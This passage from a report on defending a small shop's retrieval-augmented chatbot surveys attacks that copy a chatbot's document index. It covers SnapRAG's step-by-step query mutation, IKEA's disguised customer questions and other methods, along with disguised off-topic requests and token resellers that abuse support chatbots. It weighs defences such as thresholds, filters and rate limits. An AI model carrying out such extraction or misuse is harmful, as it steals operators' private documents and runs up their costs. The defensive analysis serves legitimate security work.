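An attacker doesn't know how many chunks there are or what they are about. If every query returned k chunks at random from an index of M, the share seen after n queries would be on average

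1 − (1 − k/M)ⁿ

With M = 1,000 and k = 3, the attacker would have half the index after 231 queries and 95% after about 1,000. Real searches return documents much less evenly. A general page about tents comes up repeatedly, while a note on one discontinued stove appears only when a query closely matches it.

The earliest attacks used fixed lists of web text or quiz questions, and many of their queries retrieved the same chunks. Later attacks use the text they have already extracted to choose new queries. RAG-Thief asks a language model to continue a stolen passage, which can lead to the neighbouring chunk of the same document. RAGCrawler, the attack in *Connect the Dots*, maps the things and relationships mentioned so far and looks for gaps. If the map shows a software fix for two faults but none for a third, the next query is about the third. *ALDEN* (Lyu, He and colleagues, 2026) estimates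 how the index is divided among topics and uses the estimate to choose further queries.

The attacker can tell that the copy is nearly complete when new questions mostly return text already collected. Two separate runs also give a rough estimate of how many chunks the index holds. If one run finds 300 chunks and the other 400, with 120 in common, the index holds about 300 × 400 / 120 = 1,000. The true number is probably higher, because easily found chunks tend to turn up in both runs.

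Many chatbots use a language model to rewrite each question before the search, so that vague questions find the right pages. Zhang, Dong and colleagues found that this rewriting also helped badly designed extraction queries reach more of the index.

### Six attacks, with and without a threshold

Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, compared six attacks under the same conditions. Their indexes came from medical consultations, emails from the energy company Enron, Harry Potter text and a Pokémon encyclopedia. They also tried four defences:

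- a *similarity threshold*, which discards retrieved chunks that are not similar enough to the question
- a *query filter*, a language model that rejects messages with an apparent intention to extract documents
- a line in the system prompt against revealing raw or private passages
- an instruction to summarise the passages, giving no more than the question requires

Their main measure for the search is *retrieval effectiveness*:

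distinct target chunks retrieved / all chunks retrieved

Suppose a visitor who wants Northbeck's whole index sends four queries, and each returns three chunks. If six of the twelve chunks are distinct, retrieval effectiveness is 6/12, or 50%.

The table gives the averages over the four collections.

| Attack | How it steers the search | No defence | Similarity threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random text | A language model writes a random sentence | 11.7% | 6.0% |
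| Random tokens | Strings together random pieces of words | 20.3% | 11.2% |
| Random embeddings | Builds a text to match the embedding of a random Wikipedia sentence | 56.9% | 28.7% |
| DGEA | Builds a text to match a point far from everything extracted so far | 60.9% | 24.0% |
| CopyBreak | Alternates new subjects with text that might come before or after a stolen passage | 26.5% | 22.4% |
| IKEA (from *Silent Leaks*) | Asks ordinary questions about related keywords | 24.5% | 31.3% |

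DGEA (dynamic greedy embedding attack) does best when the chatbot has no defence, but it works well only if the attacker uses the same embedding model as the chatbot. Its queries are token strings tailored to one embedding model, and another model gives them different embeddings. Qi and colleagues found it much less effective when the two models differed, which probably explains why it retrieved only 5–17% of the possible maximum in the *LeakDojo* experiments. IKEA and CopyBreak use natural-language queries, so they lose little when the models differ.

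All six attacks improved when each new query also had to differ from the earlier queries. Without a defence, DGEA rose to 67.2% and IKEA to 35.5%, so attacks can do better than the table shows.

### How a defence can raise the attacker's score

The threshold appears to help IKEA, probably because it removes chunks from both the numerator and the denominator.

In the Northbeck example, the visitor retrieved twelve chunks, six of them distinct. Suppose a threshold discards five of the twelve, mostly repeats, and leaves seven, five of them distinct. Retrieval effectiveness is now 5/7, or 71%, although the visitor has one fewer distinct chunk. If the threshold had instead discarded mostly new chunks, leaving only two distinct ones among the seven, the score would have dropped to 29%.

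DGEA is closer to the second case. It targets points far from the text it has already retrieved. Even the chunks nearest those points are often not very close, so the threshold discards much of the new material. IKEA's questions are about subjects the index covers. They also depend on earlier replies, so the threshold may have changed the later ones.

The increase did not recur in two further tests, where IKEA's effectiveness fell with the threshold from 15.8% to 13.7% on Chinese medical documents and from 24.2% to 22.2% on Vietnamese ones. Northbeck would do better to count the distinct chunks an attack obtains, since those are what it stands to lose.

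### Questions that could come from a customer

IKEA (implicit knowledge extraction attack) starts with keywords related to the documents, which *Silent Leaks* calls anchor concepts. For Northbeck, these might include groundsheets, waterproofing and gas canisters. The software turns a keyword into an ordinary question and checks the reply. It then favours keywords that produced information, and others close to them in meaning, and avoids those that produced none.

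The benchmark's query filter blocked most queries from the other five attacks, because each contained a command to repeat the retrieved text. It was ineffective against IKEA, which uses no such command. A question about waterproofing a tent is harmless even when an attacker asks it, so the evidence of an attack is in the series of questions, as it is when a system prompt is extracted in stages.

This disguise makes the copy less accurate, because a chatbot answers ordinary questions in its own words and leaves out whatever isn't relevant. On the Vietnamese documents, the wording of IKEA's replies had a similarity of 2 out of 100 to the retrieved text, compared with 99 for DGEA. The gap overstates the difference somewhat, because Qi and colleagues compared each IKEA reply with all the retrieved chunks joined together, and a short answer scores badly against a long text even if everything in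 it is correct. Still, IKEA copies wording poorly, so it is much better suited to collecting facts, such as the prices in a supplier's list, than to copying a novel.

### SnapRAG

Most of these attacks use a language model to write the queries, which costs the attacker money. Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues (2026), in *SNAPRAG*, do without one. Their attack works as follows:

1. The attacker sends a starting text with a command to reproduce the retrieved passages, and stores the passages in the reply.
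2. Software on the attacker's computer takes a stored passage and replaces some of its tokens, so that its embedding moves away from the original and from other queries made from it. It produces up to six variants at different distances.
3. The attacker sends the most distant variants first, each with the command attached.
4. The software discards passages it already has, and the new ones go back to step 2.

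The embeddings come from the attacker's own model, which does not have to match the chatbot's.

Coşğun and colleagues tested SnapRAG on five chatbots, each with an index of 1,000 passages. They sent at most 2,000 queries to three of the chatbots and at most 1,000 to the other two. They counted a passage as recovered if a stolen text scored above 0.5 on a measure of shared wording, so some copies may have been far from perfect.

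| Documents | Model | Passages per query | Queries to recover half | Recovered in total | Recovered with a guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical texts | Llama 3.2 3B | 3 | 997 | 69.7% | 58.0% |
| Wikipedia | Phi-3.5 mini | 5 | 942 | 68.5% | 50.7% |
| Mixed subjects | Llama 3.2 3B | 5 | 453 | 79.3% | 75.3% |
| Covid-19 research | Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 219 | 92.1% | 91.8% |
| Scientific papers | Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 208 | 96.9% | 96.3% |

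Without the guard, SnapRAG recovered more than RAG-Thief and the attack from *Pirates of the RAG* on all five chatbots. With the guard, it still recovered the most on four of them, at 58.0–96.3%. On the fifth, the Wikipedia chatbot, RAG-Thief recovered 55.9% and SnapRAG recovered 50.7%.

Even so, the attack took three to seven times as many queries to reach half the index as random drawing would have. The hard part was finding passages that the search rarely returns. Refusals don't seem to be the main reason for the extra queries. When the researchers gave the attacker the retrieved passages directly on the mixed-subject chatbot, it still took 412 queries, against 453 when it had to get them from the replies.

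The guard was Llama Guard 3, a general classifier for harmful content, and it often seems to have reacted to the subject of the passages. On the biomedical chatbot, 248 of its 311 unsafe verdicts were for specialised advice. On the Wikipedia chatbot, 405 of 816 were for hate. The experiment shows that a general safety filter gives little protection against copying, but it doesn't test a filter built to prevent copying.

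All five chatbots used small models, with three to eight billion parameters. Larger models may behave differently, although the *LeakDojo* results give no reason to expect them to be safer. The indexes were small too, but many shops and councils have no more than 1,000 passages.

Coşğun and colleagues estimate that, at the price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, the chatbot's replies would cost $7–12 by the time the attacker has copied half the passages. The operator of a public site pays for these replies. Judging by the average times per query, the attacker needs a suitable computer for about a day.

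The same study shows how much the result depends on what counts as copying. RAGCrawler, which asks for information without demanding the passages themselves, reproduced at most 1% of the passages closely enough to count as copies, but the searches behind its useful answers retrieved 38–84% of the index. That range probably overstates what the attacker learned, because an answer may use only one of the ten passages retrieved for it.

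### Keeping private text out

The best protection is to index only what the operator would be willing to publish. Northbeck could have its software collect pages from an approved list and have an employee check every uploaded file. It could also rewrite past support conversations as general questions and answers, removing customers' details, before indexing them. When the company takes a page off its website, it should also remove that page from the index. These measures work equally well against every attack described here and also prevent accidental disclosure to honest visitors.

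Automatic rewriting is a weaker substitute. Qi and colleagues tested SAGE, which uses a language model to replace the whole collection with a paraphrase. On the two collections where they could afford to try it, SAGE reduced the similarity between replies and original text more than any other defence that works on the content of replies. Rewriting the 1,300 Pokémon entries cost $1.60, but they estimated that the 517,000 Enron emails would cost $6,097. Because SAGE is designed to preserve meaning, it can protect an author's wording but will not reliably hide facts such as a supplier's price.

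If a chatbot needs documents that only certain people may see, the software should check the user's permissions before the search and exclude any chunks that user may not see. Telling the model to keep a retrieved chunk private is no more reliable than telling it to keep a password private. Northbeck has no visitor accounts, so the simplest arrangement is separate indexes for the public and for employees. If it later lets customers log in, the server should search only the logged-in customer's records.

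### Thresholds and their cost

A similarity threshold is easy to add and saves money by keeping irrelevant chunks out of the context. Qi and colleagues tried values from −1, which lets everything through, up to 0.7. A threshold of 0 made no difference. At 0.3, DGEA and the three random attacks became notably less effective because their similarity scores were low, mostly around 0.2 for DGEA. CopyBreak and IKEA, with scores around 0.4, were less affected.

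With the threshold at 0.5 or 0.7, almost no attack retrieved anything. But the search's recall, the share of relevant chunks it finds for legitimate questions, fell steeply as the threshold rose from 0.3 to 0.7. This trade-off is hard to avoid because an attacker who asks ordinary customer questions gets the same scores as a customer.

Typical scores also differ between embedding models, so Northbeck can't just adopt 0.3. It could take a few hundred real questions from its logs, find the score of the chunk each one needs, and set the threshold just below most of those scores. That would block nonsense queries without turning away many customers.

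### Filters and summaries

A query filter works well against undisguised commands. When Zhang, Dong and colleagues tested one on DeepSeek-V3 with financial documents, it reduced the leakage from all six attacks to 2% or less. When they hid the command inside a seemingly harmless task, leakage rose to 11–60%, in most cases higher than the original attacks had achieved without a filter. A second filter, which blocked replies that closely matched the retrieved text, reduced leakage to 3–30%. Like an overlap filter for the system prompt, it can also block legitimate answers, such as the exact wording of the returns policy.

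Summarising the passages makes it harder to copy their wording. On the Vietnamese documents, it reduced the similarity between replies and retrieved text from 100 to 4 for the random-token attack and from 99 to 13 for DGEA. It was less effective on the Chinese documents, where similarity for the random-token attack fell only from 61 to 36.

Summarising also makes answers worse for honest visitors. Zhang, Dong and colleagues found that it lowered *faithfulness*, the extent to which answers stick to what the passages say. Across their experiments, the more faithful chatbots also leaked more. A summary of Northbeck's returns policy might leave out the exception for used tents that the customer was asking about. Summarising is therefore a poor choice for public documents. It makes more sense for a publisher that sells its text, though a summary still reveals facts from that text.

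### Limits on each visitor

SnapRAG needed between 208 and 997 queries to recover half of a small index, far more than a customer is likely to send. If Northbeck allowed each user 30 messages a day, one attacker would need between 7 and 34 days. Without accounts, though, the limit has to rely on something like a network address, and someone with 20 addresses could finish within two days.

A limit for the whole site would not help much, because 997 queries are only 2% of the traffic if the chatbot gives 50,000 replies a month. Northbeck could instead look for visitors whose questions keep retrieving chunks that other visitors' questions don't, since SnapRAG and similar attacks search for those chunks. A customer with an unusual stove will sometimes do the same, so slowing such visitors down would be safer than blocking them. Limits on volume do not protect the supplier's price list, which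 an attacker may be able to get with the first question.

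## Off-topic requests and free use of the operator's model

Some visitors with no interest in Northbeck's documents or instructions use the model behind its chatbot for essays, code or recipes, at Northbeck's expense. Northbeck has to decide which requests the chatbot should answer before it can prevent this.

### What belongs in scope

A chatbot's *scope* is the set of requests the operator wants it to answer. Northbeck's system prompt limits the chatbot to its products, orders and returns, which sounds clear until customers send requests like these:

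- **"Is your two-person tent better than the one at the shop across the road?"** Many honest customers want to know this, so refusing would lose sales. But the index contains nothing about the rival's tent, and the model might invent a weight or a price for it. Northbeck could have the chatbot give the facts about its own tent and leave the comparison to the customer.
- **"Write a poem about your two-person tent."** The subject is a Northbeck product, but the task is creative writing. A rule that mentions only subjects lets the poem through, so the system prompt should also list permitted tasks, such as answering questions and helping people choose.
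- **"I burned my hand on your stove. What should I do?"** This is a medical question, but a refusal could do real harm. Northbeck could have the software show a fixed text, approved by someone qualified, with the emergency number. Fixed text is safer than a generated reply because models get such details wrong. When Futurism posed as a suicidal customer to Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, the hotline numbers it gave were frequently wrong.
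- **"Write a Python script for my order."** Northbeck can test this by removing the words about the order. If the same script would serve any other purpose equally well, the order is only a disguise. A question about the total weight of the order would fail to make sense without it.

The Python request is a *disguised off-topic request*, an out-of-scope request reworded to look in scope while asking for the same thing.

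Off-topic requests are easy to confuse with harmful and unanswerable ones. A request is off-topic if the operator doesn't want the chatbot to handle it, harmful if the answer could do harm, and unanswerable if the documents don't contain the answer. A question about photosynthesis is off-topic but harmless. A question about the weight of next year's tent is in scope, but the chatbot can't answer it if Northbeck hasn't published the figure. The chatbot should then say that it doesn't know. If it says that it only discusses camping equipment, the customer will reasonably think it is broken.

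### Why retrieval does not keep a chatbot on topic

A chatbot built on a shop's documents can still talk about other subjects, because retrieval doesn't remove what the model learned in training. It can explain photosynthesis even when the search returns only passages about tents. An instruction to rely only on the passages discourages this, but the model may not follow it.

A minimum similarity score doesn't stop all off-topic requests. If a visitor asks how to wash a tent and adds a request for an essay, the search finds good passages on tent care, and the essay request reaches the model along with them. A disguised request can pass too, because the words that make it look in scope also make it similar to passages in the index.

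### Testing 21 chatbots with exam questions

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured how well models keep to a scope set by their system prompts. They wrote prompts for 21 chatbots, including a bank's help assistant and a hotel booking assistant, and ran each on 20 open-weight models (models that anyone can download). None of the chatbots had a document store.

The researchers took 3,351 short off-topic questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from anatomy to international law. A language model then rewrote each question for each chatbot, placing it in a long workplace scenario from the chatbot's field, presenting the possible answers as choices in a routine form, and adding reasons why the chatbot should not refuse. A second model judged that 98.55% of the rewritten questions preserved the original content.

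According to the study's summary, models missed an average of 12.24% of plain off-topic questions and 70.72% of disguised ones. The first figure matches the average for only three large models, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen-3 235B and Gemma-3 27B. Across the 12 models in the main English comparison, the averages are about 30% and 74%. The summary is therefore about right for disguised questions, but many models also answer plain ones.

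Five models were 12–14 percentage points less accurate on the exam questions disguised for the bank's chatbot than on the originals. A visitor who wants correct answers would therefore do better with a general-purpose chatbot.

### The operational-safety score

A chatbot can refuse every off-topic question by refusing everything. Lei and colleagues therefore combine refusals with *acceptance*, the share of in-scope questions that the chatbot agrees to answer. Let A be acceptance, P the share of plain off-topic questions refused, and D the share of disguised ones refused. Then

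R = (P + D) / 2

operational safety = 2AR / (A + R)

For GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, A is 99.32, P is 80.42 and D is 35.82. This gives R = 58.12 and a score of

2 × 99.32 × 58.12 / (99.32 + 58.12) = 73.33

The formula is a harmonic mean, which is low whenever either of its two parts is low. A chatbot that answers everything scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50.

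| Model | In-scope accepted | Plain refused | Disguised refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Open-weight* | | | | |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% | 73.3 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9 |
| *Closed* | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1 |
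| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% | 79.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% | 77.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% | 60.1 |

The score is a poor guide to which model a shop should choose. Mistral 24B scores higher than Qwen-3 235B, yet it refused more than a quarter of the legitimate questions. Few shops would accept that many refusals to stop disguised exam questions. The formula also gives plain and disguised questions equal weight, though disguised ones are probably much rarer on a real site. If they made up 5% of off-topic requests, GPT-OSS 120B would score 87.5.

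Two of the closed models did very well, but cheaper models from the same families did not, and a small shop is likely to rent a cheap one. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The researchers also got GPT-5 and a Claude Opus model to answer an off-topic coding question by disguising it further, but withheld the method. One success on each model shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would work.

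The study concludes that reasoning before answering makes models more vulnerable, but its results are mixed. Among the Qwen-3 models, reasoning lowered the 32B version's refusal rate on disguised questions from 17% to 4%, while the 30B version's rose from 24% to 93%. The 30B and 4B models, which both improved greatly, had separately trained versions for reasoning, whereas the 32B was a single model with reasoning switched on or off. The training may therefore matter more than the reasoning itself.

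### Whether one off-topic answer shows lost control

Lei and colleagues argue that a chatbot which answers a forbidden but harmless question has fundamentally lost control. They treat the answer as a sign that other safeguards may fail too. They also mention the case in which Air Canada had to honour what its chatbot told a customer.

Their best evidence comes from a further experiment with a human resources chatbot. They first asked a disguised off-topic question that the model had previously answered, then another off-topic question in the same conversation. Llama 3.3's refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 53.0% for plain questions and from 68.9% to 2.8% for disguised ones. Mistral 24B still refused almost all plain questions, but its refusal rate for disguised ones fell from 92.9% to 29.2%. One lapse can lead to more in the same conversation, probably because the model continues the pattern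 in its context.

This shows only that an off-topic answer leads to more off-topic answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku's results suggest that the wider inference is wrong. It answered 92% of the plain questions but refused 78% of the disguised ones, which were more manipulative. A model that had lost control should have answered more of the disguised questions than the plain ones. More likely, it treated a plain exam question as harmless but the pressure not to refuse as an attack, which the system prompts told it to resist.

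A chatbot can stay on topic and still fail in other ways. Kaya and colleagues' water-bottle chatbot stayed on topic when given a hardened prompt, but on some models it still misused its Slack tool. Air Canada's chatbot gave a wrong answer to a question about the airline's own fares, which no topic rule would have blocked.

An off-topic answer is still a useful warning, because it shows that the model broke a clear rule in its system prompt. Northbeck shouldn't rely on the same prompt to limit refunds. But it needs to test refunds separately, because the chatbot's response to a question about photosynthesis is weak evidence of how it will handle them.

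### Exam questions as stand-ins for real requests

Exam questions are practical for a study like this because they have known answers and hardly anyone would think a bank's chatbot should answer questions on astronomy. But they differ from what people seeking free use of the model want, in ways that affect the results.

Someone using the operator's model for free typically wants a program, an essay or a translation. The answer to an exam question can be a single letter, which fits easily into a made-up form, whereas 80 lines of Python would look out of place in a camping shop's reply. The 70.72% therefore doesn't measure the chance of getting free code. The error could go the other way for plain requests, because models have seen many exam questions in training and may tend to answer them.

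The in-scope questions are also easier than real ones. ChatGPT wrote them, mostly as multiple-choice questions, and three people checked them. The researchers replaced any question a checker considered out of scope. This left a clean test set but removed requests like the one about the burned hand, where false refusals are most likely. Northbeck could build a better test from its own logs by having two employees label each request separately. If they disagree on a request, the scope probably needs a clearer rule.

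### Prohibitions in the system prompt

Lei and colleagues added the parts of a system prompt one at a time to test what each contributes. The table shows averages for five open-weight models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma-3 27B, Mistral 24B, Phi-4 and Qwen-3 30B). The parts were identified from the order of headings in the published prompts.

| Prompt contains | Plain refused | Disguised refused | Legitimate questions refused |
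|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction, role and permitted behaviour | 60% | 6% | 13% |
| + forbidden behaviour | 65% | 10% | 12% |
| + rules for resisting manipulation | 83% | 27% | 14% |
| + a ready-made refusal | 89% | 34% | 18% |
| + examples and summary | 86% | 30% | 19% |

The list of forbidden behaviour helped only a little. The rules for resisting manipulation were more effective, perhaps because they included an instruction to discard off-topic requests bundled with legitimate ones. Each result includes the effect of all the earlier parts of the prompt, so the later parts might have helped less if they had come first. The examples and the summary made the prompt longer without improving any of the averages.

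The study describes the effect on legitimate questions as marginal, but Mistral 24B refused 9% of them with the shortest prompt and 28% with the full one. Llama 3.3's refusal rate rose only from 0.5% to 4%. Northbeck should therefore test each addition to the prompt on real customers' questions, using the model it rents.

A ban on a specific task can also help, as the ban on programming did against forged system messages in the water-bottle experiment.

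### A reminder after the question

The system prompt comes at the start of the context, and a long disguised question can weaken its effect on the model's response. Lei and colleagues tested adding a short text after the visitor's message. One version, P-ground, tells the model to forget the text above, return to the system prompt and decide whether to answer. The other, Q-ground, tells it to reduce the question to its simplest form first, which removes much of the disguise.

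| Model | Disguised refused: no reminder | P-ground | Q-ground | Legitimate refused: no reminder | P-ground | Q-ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4% | 85% | 37% | 0.4% | 2% | 9% |
| Qwen-3 30B | 24% | 97% | 73% | 15% | 14% | 11% |
| Phi-4 | 28% | 80% | 75% | 5% | 16% | 9% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 18% | 69% | 19% | 26% | 63% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 63% | 73% | 75% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 37% | 94% | 71% | 3% | 43% | 18% |

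P-ground raised Llama 3.3's operational-safety score from 54 to 95 and added very few false refusals. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, however, refused 43% of legitimate questions with P-ground. The effect also depends on language. With P-ground, Mistral 24B refused slightly fewer legitimate questions in English, but its false refusals in Hindi rose from 33% to 81%.

Both reminders also require the model to begin its reply with a yes or no to show whether it will answer. Some of the gain may come from this forced decision, and an operator could use it without the rest of the reminder. Software would have to remove the yes or no before the visitor sees the reply.

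P-ground needs rewording for a retrieval-augmented chatbot because its instruction to forget the text above could lead the model to disregard the retrieved passages it needs to answer correctly. Northbeck could instead repeat its scope rule after the question. This would add perhaps 50 tokens per turn, but no one has shown that it would work as well as the original wording, and the experiments did not include attackers who knew about the reminder.

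### Topic classifiers

A separate model, called a *guard classifier*, can check whether a message is on topic before it reaches the chatbot. The classifier needs examples to learn from, which a new chatbot doesn't have. In *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) trained the classifier on invented examples instead.

GPT-4o generated more than two million pairs of system prompts and user messages, about half of them off-topic. Two small classifiers, trained on part of this data, estimate the probability that a message is off-topic for a given system prompt. Because they take the system prompt as input, an operator can use them for a new chatbot without retraining. The cross-encoder processes the prompt and message together, while the bi-encoder converts each into embeddings before comparing them.

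The study reports *recall*, the share of off-topic messages caught, and *precision*, the share of blocked messages that really were off-topic. If half the test messages are off-topic, the share of legitimate messages blocked is

recall × (1 − precision) / precision

On a real site, far fewer than half of the messages are off-topic. The table applies the measured rates to 1,000 messages, assuming that 50 are off-topic and 950 are legitimate.

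| Method | Precision | Recall | Off-topic messages caught | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-encoder | 0.99 | 0.99 | 50 | 10 |
| Bi-encoder | 0.99 | 0.95 | 48 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini as a separate classifier | 0.95 | 0.99 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-4o told to refuse off-topic requests | 0.94 | 0.97 | 49 | 59 |
| Cosine similarity between message and system prompt | 0.97 | 0.42 | 21 | 12 |

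Despite its precision of 0.94, GPT-4o would refuse more customers than free users on this site. The trained classifiers do much better and take about 0.03 seconds per message on an older graphics card.

They probably perform worse in practice, because the test messages came from the same generator as the training data. When Chua and colleagues paired harmful prompts from three outside collections with random system prompts, the cross-encoder caught 74–83% of them and the bi-encoder 86–99%. The study also didn't test messages disguised as on-topic.

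The classifier also judges only one message at a time. Without the previous question, "And does the blue one come in a larger size?" has no visible connection with camping. Northbeck could include the last few messages, though the classifier would need training on conversations to use them well. Because the classifier outputs a probability, Northbeck could also block only the clearest off-topic messages and leave the rest to the model.

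### Training a model to stay on topic

The alternative is to train the chatbot's own model. In *CantTalkAboutThis*, an early example from NVIDIA, Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024) generated 1,080 conversations between customers and chatbots in nine fields. They inserted off-topic questions, which they call distractors, together with a standard refusal. They then tested models on banking, which they had left out of the training data.

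| Model | Distractors written by people: caught | On-topic messages refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 53% | 0.3% |
| NVIDIA 43B, before training | 10% | 0.9% |
| NVIDIA 43B, trained on GPT-4's conversations | 75% | 0.5% |
| NVIDIA 43B, trained on Mixtral's conversations | 95% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, before training | 16% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on Mixtral's conversations | 81% | 0.5% |

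The scoring may exaggerate the gain. Software counted a response as a refusal if it contained phrases such as "I am sorry", which the trained models had learned word for word. A model that steered the customer back to banking in its own words could be scored as failing.

GPT-4 Turbo caught 74% of the generated distractors, but distractors written by people were harder to catch. People tended to change the subject gradually. After a chatbot books a flight to Miami, a request for a book recommendation is an obvious change of topic, but a question about beaches near Miami seems like a natural next step. Some airlines would be glad to answer it, so whether it counts as off-topic depends partly on the chatbot's intended scope. Nearly all the models also became easier to distract as conversations grew longer.

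Training can make a model less likely to refuse off-topic questions. When Lei and colleagues trained Qwen-3 4B on 2,000 example questions, half of them off-topic, its refusals of plain off-topic questions fell from 60% to 3%. Their examples were mostly single questions, whereas the NVIDIA team placed distractors inside on-topic conversations, which may explain part of the difference in results. Northbeck can't easily train a model it rents, so this training is mainly an option for the model's maker.

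### Refusing when the search finds nothing

If no passage reaches a minimum similarity score, the software can send a fixed reply without calling the language model. Northbeck then pays only for a search when someone simply asks for an essay on photosynthesis. A reply such as "I couldn't find anything about this in our information" also suits unanswerable questions, so the software doesn't have to distinguish them from off-topic requests.

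As explained above, the method works only against undisguised requests, and the threshold determines how many of those it stops. The closest measurement comes from Chua and colleagues, whose cosine-similarity test caught 42% of off-topic messages. However, their test compared each message with the system prompt, and comparing it with hundreds of passages might work better.

The main drawback of a threshold is that it can refuse legitimate messages. "Thanks" and "What about the blue one?" match no passage well, though rewriting follow-up questions before the search can fix the second. A strict threshold also discards passages that customers need, as it did in the benchmark by Qi and colleagues, so Northbeck should set it low enough to block only requests that have nothing to do with camping.

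### Amazon's Rufus

Public examples of free use in 2026 mostly involve Amazon. On 6 March, an X user posted a screenshot of Rufus answering a technical question about digitising touch-sensor data for robots, and recommended Rufus as a way to use Claude for free. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Rufus AI shopping assistant can be easily jailbroken* reports that the site's testers got an answer about the differences between ARM and x86 processors on their first attempt. Rufus began to answer a question about whether the AI bubble would burst, then stopped abruptly, and the testers' other attempts failed.

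The headline overstates what the tests showed. A reader pointed out that someone choosing a laptop might well ask about ARM and x86. When the Italian site Punto Informatico asked Rufus the same question for *L'assistente AI di Amazon va oltre lo shopping*, Rufus answered and then linked to laptops for sale. The site doubted that "jailbreak" was the right word and suggested that Amazon might be deliberately lenient with off-topic questions. Getting Rufus to answer was not a jailbreak as this report uses the term, because the model's maker has no rule against discussing processors.

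Amazon had reason to tolerate the occasional robotics question. Modern Retail's *Why Amazon discontinued its AI-powered Rufus chatbot for Alexa shopping agent* reports that 300 million customers used Rufus in 2025 and that it brought in nearly $12 billion in additional annualised sales, by Amazon's own figures. At that scale, a false refusal that loses a sale can easily cost more than a free answer. Amazon replaced Rufus with Alexa for Shopping in May 2026, so the tests are weak evidence about its current assistant.

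### What free use costs

*AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026), an article in CIO, a magazine for IT managers, treats free use as a serious threat to budgets. It reproduces social media examples in which an Amazon chatbot supplied code and a recipe for spaghetti bolognese. Nik Kale, who works on AI security for two industry bodies, told the magazine that a normal support exchange takes 200–300 tokens and a coding request over 2,000. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst, estimated that off-purpose or complex requests could use a quarter or more of the budget if they made up 5–8% of traffic.

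Gogia's estimate follows from Kale's figures. If 5% of exchanges use 2,000 tokens and the rest use 250, that 5% accounts for 30% of all tokens. But the calculation leaves out the system prompt and retrieved passages.

Suppose Northbeck's chatbot gives 50,000 replies a month, each with 2,000 tokens of input and a length taken from Kale's figures. Suppose also that input tokens cost $1 per million and output tokens cost $5 per million.

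| | Normal question | Coding request |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 2,000 tokens, $0.0020 | 2,000 tokens, $0.0020 |
| Output | 250 tokens, $0.00125 | 2,000 tokens, $0.0100 |
| Cost of one reply | $0.00325 | $0.0120 |
| Replies a month | 47,500 | 2,500 |
| Cost a month | $154 | $30 |

The coding requests now cost under four times as much as normal ones and make up 16% of the bill, but the total bill is only $30 a month. With a model ten times as expensive, it would be $300, which might justify a few hours of a programmer's time but not a defence that turns away customers.

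Resending the earlier code adds to the cost of long conversations. Twenty coding requests, each with a 100-token question, would cost about $0.64 in one conversation, compared with $0.24 if the visitor sent them separately.

The experts in the article disagree about how many people will use support chatbots for unrelated tasks. Justin St-Maurice of Info-Tech Research Group asks why anyone would use a shop's chatbot when ChatGPT has a free version. Kale replies that free versions soon run into limits, whereas support chatbots often have none and may run more capable models. St-Maurice's point seems stronger for people typing by hand, since Northbeck's chatbot is awkward for programming and the free alternatives are good. Kale's point applies mainly to people who automate their requests.

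### Resellers

Automated free use can be a business. Hackaday's *Cheap AI Token Resellers* (2026) describes services that obtain access to leading models by fraud and resell it at about a tenth of the normal price. Most of the methods it lists target the model companies, for example through free trial accounts and stolen cards, but some resellers also send their customers' requests through badly built support chatbots.

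Vercel's *Protecting against token theft*, from a web hosting company that sells protection against such abuse, explains how this works. The reseller writes an adapter, a small program that makes the chatbot look like an ordinary OpenAI or Anthropic connection. Customers can then use it with standard coding tools. The requests go out through many home internet addresses, so each address stays below the chatbot's limit. (Vercel's example is Chipotle's chatbot, which the company told CIO does not use generative AI.)

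At the prices assumed above, one coding request per second would cost Northbeck about $31,000 a month. Coding tools also send long files with their requests, so the bill could be several times higher if the server accepts messages of any length. There is no public count of the support chatbots that resellers use in this way. But automated requests could cost Northbeck a thousand times as much as the 2,500 requests typed by hand, so it should design its limits for automated use.

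Topic rules make a chatbot less useful to a reseller, whose customers need correct answers to nearly every request. A defence that blocks 80% of coding requests would spoil the reseller's service, even though it would not stop a prankster. Hackaday similarly argues that making the tokens harder to get encourages resellers to look elsewhere.

### Caps on length, rate and spending

An attacker can also run up the operator's bill with on-topic requests, for instance by asking for long comparisons of every tent in the shop. Security engineers call an attack meant to cause costs *denial of wallet*. A topic filter won't stop these requests, so operators need limits that apply whatever the subject.

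OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* covers such attacks in its risk list and recommends rejecting inputs above a reasonable size. Invicti reports that the entry rose from tenth to sixth place in 2026, with more emphasis on reasoning models and on the gap between the attacker's costs and the operator's. In a few seconds, a visitor can type a short logic puzzle that makes a reasoning model generate thousands of hidden tokens. The operator pays for these tokens, so output limits should count them.

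Each kind of cap has a weakness that another can partly cover.

| Cap | What it stops | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
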